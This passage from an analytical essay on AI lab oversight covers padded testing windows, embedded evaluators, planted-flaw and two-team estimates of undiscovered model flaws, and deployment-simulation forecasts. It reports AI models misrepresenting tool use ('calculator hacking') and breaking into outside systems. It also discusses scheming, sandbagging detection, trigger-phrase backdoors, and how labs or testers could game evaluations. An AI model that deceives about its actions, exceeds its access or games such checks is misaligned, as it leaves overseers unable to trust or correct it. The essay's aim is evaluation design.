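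More specific statements would make the law more useful against windows that labs pad but report truthfully. Dean and Larsen want companies to state in their computing reports that they have not used the main loopholes. They want the reports published as part of companies' SB 53 frameworks until a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures, is available. A lab could make similar statements about testing, such as that it did not train the model after June 20, or that outside testers worked on the released weights for at least nine days. If the lab had padded the window by swapping versions, one of these statements would be false, and a prosecutor would have a specific claim to disprove.

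Such statements take little effort, and Dean and Larsen think executives would check them carefully to avoid being caught lying. The check can fail because employees may hide facts from their leadership. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith also gives a lab some room to mislead, especially if it words its claims loosely ("substantially the same model").

Employees can explain things that logs don't record, such as why a checkpoint went to testers when it did. SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out contractors, so an outside evaluator who works inside a lab but is paid by another organization would probably have to rely on the terms of a contract. Whistleblower protection is also more useful when the lab has made a precise public claim that an employee can contradict. If a lab says training ended on June 20, an engineer who knows it continued can report a specific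 false statement rather than an opinion that testing was rushed.

### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator would see most of this directly. Apollo Research gives a reason for embedding that has little to do with time: many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence about models that might work against it:

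- Training did not reward such behavior.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims about training and internal use concern the model's history, so an evaluator could not verify either one without the company's records, even after a year with the final checkpoint.

In an earlier essay, Amodei called for companies to take in embedded evaluators with employee-like access and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge on September 12, 2026, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

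*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, have an independent outsider assess them, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The outside assessment could reveal padding, but an auditor could meet that description with much less access than an employee has. The accord is voluntary, whereas Amodei's November essay proposes legally requiring all frontier AI companies to have embedded evaluators with roughly employee-like access.

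By then, Amodei writes, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It will have access to relevant checkpoints and monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. The other two organizations are Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI says assessors get some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and conversations with staff, depending on what each assessment needs.

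This access goes well beyond a week with a finished model. If an assessment covers the right records, the evaluator can see when a checkpoint was ready, whether training continued, and whether testers' findings arrived before the decision to release. That would expose nearly every form of padding. The access also takes up employees' time and creates a security risk by giving outsiders some of the company's most valuable secrets.

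Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but the Accord is a lower standard than Altman's pledge. He is skeptical about Goodfire's role, which looks to him a lot like contract work for OpenAI. His criticism about access seems fair as a reading of the terms. Apollo, for example, gets "selected" models and checkpoints in the first stage of its work, whereas an employee could come across something nobody had selected.

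The rules on publication matter most for catching padding. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Conversations with employees are more restricted. If an engineer tells Apollo that the company retrained a model after testing ended, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from training records. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers may not learn what information is missing.

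An embedded assessment can also include padding. If a lab took six weeks to set up accounts and permissions for a four-month project, the evaluators would lose about a third of their time before seeing anything useful, and the lab could still advertise four months of employee-like access. Evaluators could guard against this by publishing the date each kind of access began.

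## Measuring what the testing found

A complete clock rule would show how long testers had a model and which version they had, but not what they learned. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, because it did not have enough hard tasks ready. A regulator could judge testing by its results instead of its length, but labs and testers can game results too.

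### Counting findings

The obvious measure is the number of problems testers report, but it rewards trivial findings. If a trivial flaw takes 1 hour to find and a serious one takes 20, a tester with 40 hours can report 40 trivial flaws or 2 serious ones. A serious flaw would have to count for at least 20 trivial ones to be worth looking for. Testers could also reword one jailbreak ten ways and report ten findings. Weighting findings by severity helps, but the lab has a reason to set the weights low, and a tester working for bounties has a reason to set them high.

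A single finding can matter more than all the others combined. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. In a raw count, this is one finding. Longer testing of the model would probably have missed it, because the fault was in how the company ran the model.

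A low count is hard to interpret. The model may have few flaws, or the testers may have looked in the wrong place, had a weak checkpoint, or used tests that the model recognized. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how an incomplete search can miss a serious case. In July, the company searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of records and found a fourth case among them. It then searched about 481 million records and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

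The first count was too low because of where Anthropic looked, and spending more days on the same 141,000 records would not have corrected it. A reader can't interpret a count without some idea of how much the search missed.

### Planted flaws

One way to find out is to hide known flaws among the unknown ones. Someone other than the testers plants 20 flaws in a copy of the model, for example by training it to give dangerous answers whenever a certain phrase appears. The testers don't know the list and report everything they find. Suppose they report 12 planted flaws and 9 real ones. They found 12/20, or 60%, of the planted flaws. If they also found 60% of the real ones, the total number of real flaws is

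9 × 20/12 = 15

and 6 of them are still hidden.

This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. If the testers find only 30% of real flaws, their 9 findings imply a total of 30. The testers must also be unable to tell which flaws were planted, and everyone has to agree on what counts as one flaw. Twenty planted flaws is also a small sample, so testers who find 12 of them could have a true detection rate from about 39% to 78%, which puts the total between about 12 and 23.

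Planted flaws also help readers interpret a report with no findings. If testers find 60% of flaws, their chance of missing all of *N* real flaws is 0.4ᴺ, which drops below 5% when *N* reaches 4. If they find only 2 of the 20 planted flaws, the chance is 0.9ᴺ, which doesn't drop below 5% until *N* reaches 29. An empty report is therefore good evidence against four or more flaws when testers find 60% of them, but there could still be two dozen when testers find only 10%.

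Padding the testing time, for example by leaving an account open, would not improve this measure, because testers still have to find the planted flaws. The easiest way to game it is to plant flaws that are easy to find. If testers find 18 of 20 planted flaws and 9 real ones, the estimated total is only 10 real flaws, and the lab can claim that one is left. An outside body should therefore choose the planted flaws. It could file a hash of the list beforehand, as annawang suggests for model weights, so that nobody could later remove the ones testers missed. The lab might still learn what is on the list, because planting a flaw by training requires access to the weights, and it could then pass hints to the testers.

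Planting flaws by training also changes the model, so findings on the flawed copy carry over only partly to the one the lab releases. Twenty planted flaws might interfere with each other as well. Planting faults in the systems around the model would take less work and leave the model itself unchanged. Testers could, for instance, switch off a filter for one topic or slip doctored conversations into the logs that a monitor checks.

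Parts of this method are already in use on AI models. UK AISI told models to underperform and then tried to detect it. Because it knew which models had been told to underperform, it could measure how often its detectors were wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases part of its case against hidden misalignment on the company's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes". The phrase suggests that Anthropic deliberately tried to produce bad behavior through training, which is close to planting a flaw. Both exercises help show whether tests can detect a particular problem. Estimating how many real flaws remain also requires a varied set of planted flaws and a count of the real flaws found in the same search.

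### Comparing two teams' lists

The second method needs no planted flaws. Two teams test the same model separately, and someone compares their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 6 flaws are on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20 flaws, or 30%. If it found 30% of all flaws, its own 15 are 30% of the total, which is therefore

20 × 15/6 = 50

Together the teams know of 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 flaws, so 21 are still hidden. Ecologists count fish the same way, by tagging one catch, releasing it and checking how many fish in the next catch have tags.

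The estimate depends heavily on how many flaws both teams find. With 4 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 75, and with 8, about 38. A standard correction for small samples lowers the original estimate from 50 to 47. The teams must also test the same version and be able to recognize when two differently worded reports describe the same flaw.

Most importantly, one team's finding a flaw must not make the other more likely to find it. Teams with similar methods violate this assumption because they find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Suppose a model has 50 flaws, and each team has a 60% chance of finding each of the 25 easy ones but only a 10% chance for each of the 25 hard ones. On average, each team finds 17.5 flaws and they share 9.25, so the estimated total is

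17.5 × 17.5/9.25 ≈ 33

Together, the two teams have found about 26 flaws. A reader would conclude that 7 are left, when the real number is 24. More generally, if both teams have the same chance of finding any given flaw but the chance varies between flaws, the estimate is about *N*/(1 + *v*²), where *N* is the true total and *v* is the standard deviation of those chances divided by their average. The more the chances vary, the more flaws the estimate misses.

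If the teams have opposite strengths, the estimate will be too high instead. In the same example, if the second team was good at finding the flaws the first team found hard and bad at finding the ones it found easy, the teams would share only 3 findings and the estimate would be about 100. Overestimating the number of flaws is safer than underestimating it, and two such teams would also find more flaws between them.

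A lab that wanted to look thorough could hire two teams with the same training and tools, or pass one team's findings to the other as suggestions. Either would increase the overlap between their findings and make the search look nearly complete. An outsider could guard against this by choosing teams for their differences and collecting both lists before the teams talk to each other. The lab would also have to pay two teams to look for the same risk. Labs often assign different risks to different evaluators, which covers more risks but leaves no overlap to measure.

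Anthropic's early searches for break-ins found four cases, and its wide search found the same four, so the formula gives an estimated total of 4 × 4/4 = 4. Anthropic did not make this calculation, and its searches were far from independent, which weakens the estimate. The company ran them all, knew what it was looking for by the time of the wide search, and relied on AI to read the records. The wide search also began by filtering for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it would have missed any break-in that left no such sign, however many records it covered.

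### Forecasts that anyone can check later

A lab can predict how often its model will misbehave and then check whether it was right, instead of counting flaws. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method for this in June, called Deployment Simulation. The GPT-5.6 Sol forecasts used this method, with the new model writing the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations.

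*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the rest of the procedure. OpenAI picks the conversations at random from recent use of an older model. An automated audit searches the new replies for previously unseen kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI then finalizes its list of categories and an AI grader for each. The share of replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

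The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, from forbidden sexual content to lying about tool use. Across the GPT-5 series, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, such as predicting either 15 or about 7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 10.

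Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's existing tests, built from difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

| Compared with | Cases | Result for Deployment Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts | Direction of change, where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | Right in 12 of 13, against 7 of 13 |
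| Difficult prompts | GPT-5.4's rates of forbidden content | Closer in 6 of 9 |
| Previous model's rates | GPT-5.4, all categories | Closer in 11 of 20 |
| Previous model's rates | GPT-5.4, where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | Closer in 8 of 11 |

OpenAI's summary emphasizes the categories in which rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These matter most for a release, but nobody knows which they are until after the release. Emphasizing them also favors the simulation over the simpler method of repeating the previous model's rates, because that method is off by at least a factor of 1.5 in every one of them. Over all 20 categories, the simulation had no overall advantage. Williams and colleagues report this and explain that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories, which makes the simpler method hard to beat.

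The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated setup and the real one. With a perfect copy of the real setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could remove much of the error.

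Calculator hacking is also the method's best success. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when OpenAI later ran its automated audit on a simulation of that release, the audit found it. It was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI knew of in these releases, so the audit resembles a test with a single planted flaw. Finding that flaw is encouraging, but a method that catches only 5% of such flaws would still find it one time in 20.

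OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Catastrophic misuse is likely to be too rare to measure this way, so OpenAI presents the simulation as an addition to red-teaming, not a replacement. The simulation does have an advantage over most tests, because models rarely recognize it as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

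### Turning misses into a score

A regulator could require every lab to publish its forecasts before release and the actual rates afterward. Padding the testing time would not make the forecasts more accurate. A lab that tested an early checkpoint and then changed the model would tend to forecast less accurately, so forecast accuracy would partly measure how well the lab's findings carried over to the released model.

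The score should compare each lab's forecast errors with the errors it would have made by reusing the previous model's rates. Otherwise a lab could score well just because little had changed. By that standard, OpenAI's overall score for GPT-5.4 would have been about zero, meaning its forecasts were about as accurate as reusing the old rates. The regulator should also publish each lab's worst miss, because an average can hide a serious failure. If 19 forecasts are off by a factor of 1.5 and one is off by a factor of 21, the geometric mean error is still only 1.7.

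Forecasts also need a date that nobody can dispute. OpenAI calls its GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered, and Williams and colleagues fixed them before looking at the real results they would be compared with. But the forecasts used a method that OpenAI had changed after releasing the model. This is acceptable in a research paper that discloses it, but forecasts used for a public score would need to be final before release.

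Labs could still game the score by choosing categories whose rates barely change, or by forecasting high so that the released model looks better than expected. A score that penalizes errors in both directions would discourage deliberately high forecasts. Grading errors are harder to fix because the same AI graders produce both the forecast and the result. If they detect only a tenth of the deceptive replies each time, the forecast could match the result perfectly while the real rate of deception is ten times higher. An outsider would have to read a sample of conversations to check the graders.

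Outsiders can't repeat the whole exercise because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of chats that users of older ChatGPT models agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. With it, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the method picked the better behaved of two models 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. That is enough to expose a wildly wrong forecast but not to rank labs with similar scores. An embedded evaluator could do better by running the fixed graders on real conversations inside the company.

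### An evaluator's verdict on the evidence

An evaluator can also state whether a lab's evidence is good enough. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

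The review judges separately whether the risk is low and whether the lab has shown that it is. A day count or a pass mark would merge these two judgments. METR (2026) had already made this distinction in May, in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of AI automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

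Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. They published the review 67 days after the report came out and 97 days after the date it covers, too late to affect any decision to release those models. A reviewer's verdict could replace a count of testing days only if it arrived before the release.

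There is also no agreed standard for "adequate". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing safety is premature, because AI companies don't make standardized claims that anyone could check and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Two careful evaluators could therefore read the same report and reach different verdicts. This is a serious problem for comparing labs, but less of one for finding weaknesses in one lab's case, because METR gives reasons for its verdicts.

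More specific claims would help. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with its conditions and limits stated. An evaluator could mark each such claim as supported, unsupported or impossible to judge. The lab could respond by making weaker claims. One heading in Anthropic's report describes severe hidden misalignment as "somewhat unlikely". This may honestly describe what Anthropic knows, but it would be very hard to refute. To prevent labs from weakening their claims, a regulator could write the list itself.

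### Who chooses the evaluator and controls the text

A lab that dislikes strict verdicts can look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping" in a June policy framework, and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random, at least when the stakes are high. Suppose five evaluators would wrongly approve inadequate evidence 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. A lab that knows these rates can choose the most lenient evaluator and get inadequate evidence approved half the time. Random assignment lowers this to 30%, or to 20% if the agency first drops the two most lenient.

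Neither METR's reviews nor Anthropic's other outside assessments work this way yet. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as the company's evaluators, and says evaluators should have expertise and hold no equity in the company. These are sensible criteria, but Anthropic applies them itself. According to the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust that helps govern Anthropic could ask for an outside review of the risk report but had not done so.

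Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time, and the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR employees because of their personal ties to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that hosts some of them.

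The point about revocable access is hard to answer because no law requires Anthropic to give METR access. The point about ties is harder to judge from METR's published work. An evaluator under Anthropic's influence would be unlikely to call its evidence "far from adequate". But METR accepted the company's overall rating in its May and October reviews, and again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An honest evaluator would reach these verdicts if the risk was low, but so might a friendly one that was willing to criticize the methods but not the conclusion. A second evaluator with different ties and the same evidence would help distinguish between these explanations.

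Control over publication matters as much as the choice of evaluator. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change. Anthropic had a different kind of control over METR's summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR had the model for 10 business days but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee, so a comparison based only on days would miss most of its evidence.

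METR then got much deeper access, and Anthropic redacted far more. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is plausible, and such redactions are probably unavoidable when an evaluator sees valuable secrets. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

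Even a heavily redacted assessment can correct a lab's public wording. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the real figure could plausibly be higher. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

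Anthropic's June framework would give evaluators more freedom by letting them publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the lab treated them. A government agency could also act if an evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access" to do a proper job. This rule is better than a fixed number of days because the time needed depends on the work. But it works only if evaluators are willing to say they had too little time. That is easier under random assignment because the lab doesn't decide whom to invite back.

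### What the lab changed

A regulator could also ask what the lab did with the findings. For each serious finding, a record would give the date the lab received it, the checkpoint tested, the lab's response and the result of a retest. It would also list any release the lab delayed or canceled, and why. If the lab did the testing after deciding to release, the record would show findings with no response before launch.

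Labs already mention such changes, but the mentions are scattered. OpenAI says that Deployment Simulation has informed safeguards and release decisions, but its summary doesn't name a decision that changed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, lists several costly choices the company made for safety. One is its strong biological safeguards, which he says followed worrying results in trials of how much its models could help with biological work. This is the most useful kind of entry because it connects a test result to a change. A record would add the trial's name, when the results arrived and whether the safeguards then passed a retest.

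Delays are harder to interpret. Amodei's list also includes the delay of Mythos, but Mowshowitz thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several of the cases. Anthropic has also said it has no plans to release an internal model called Model 2, and *Anthropic Risk Report* considers several possible explanations. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had delayed a model and cited a safety review. In each case, outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's account of how much safety contributed to the decision.

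This makes a record of delays easy to game. A lab could announce an unrealistically early launch date and then postpone it, citing safety. It could cancel a model it never meant to sell, or leave a known flaw in place so that outside testers find it and the lab can take credit for fixing it. An embedded evaluator could detect all of these tactics from internal launch plans and bug reports that predate the testing, but a reader of system cards could not.

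A lab that never delays a release may have found and fixed its problems months earlier, during training, rather than ignored its testers. The samples are also small. If a lab releases ten models without a delay, the reasoning behind the 3/*n* bound still allows for a true delay rate of up to 26%.

Repairs are more common than delays and easier to check. A useful measure would be the share of serious findings that the lab fixed and outsiders confirmed as fixed by retesting the release version. If testers reported ten serious flaws, the lab fixed eight, and outsiders confirmed five of those fixes, the share would be 50%. OpenAI's repair of GPT-5.5's safeguards would count as a fix without independent confirmation.

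Testers could document such changes much as METR documented Anthropic's revisions to its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what METR had criticized and what changed afterward. For a model, testers could publish their original findings next to the results of the retest. The testers should compile the list of findings, because a lab that compiles its own can raise its score by leaving out the flaws it didn't fix.
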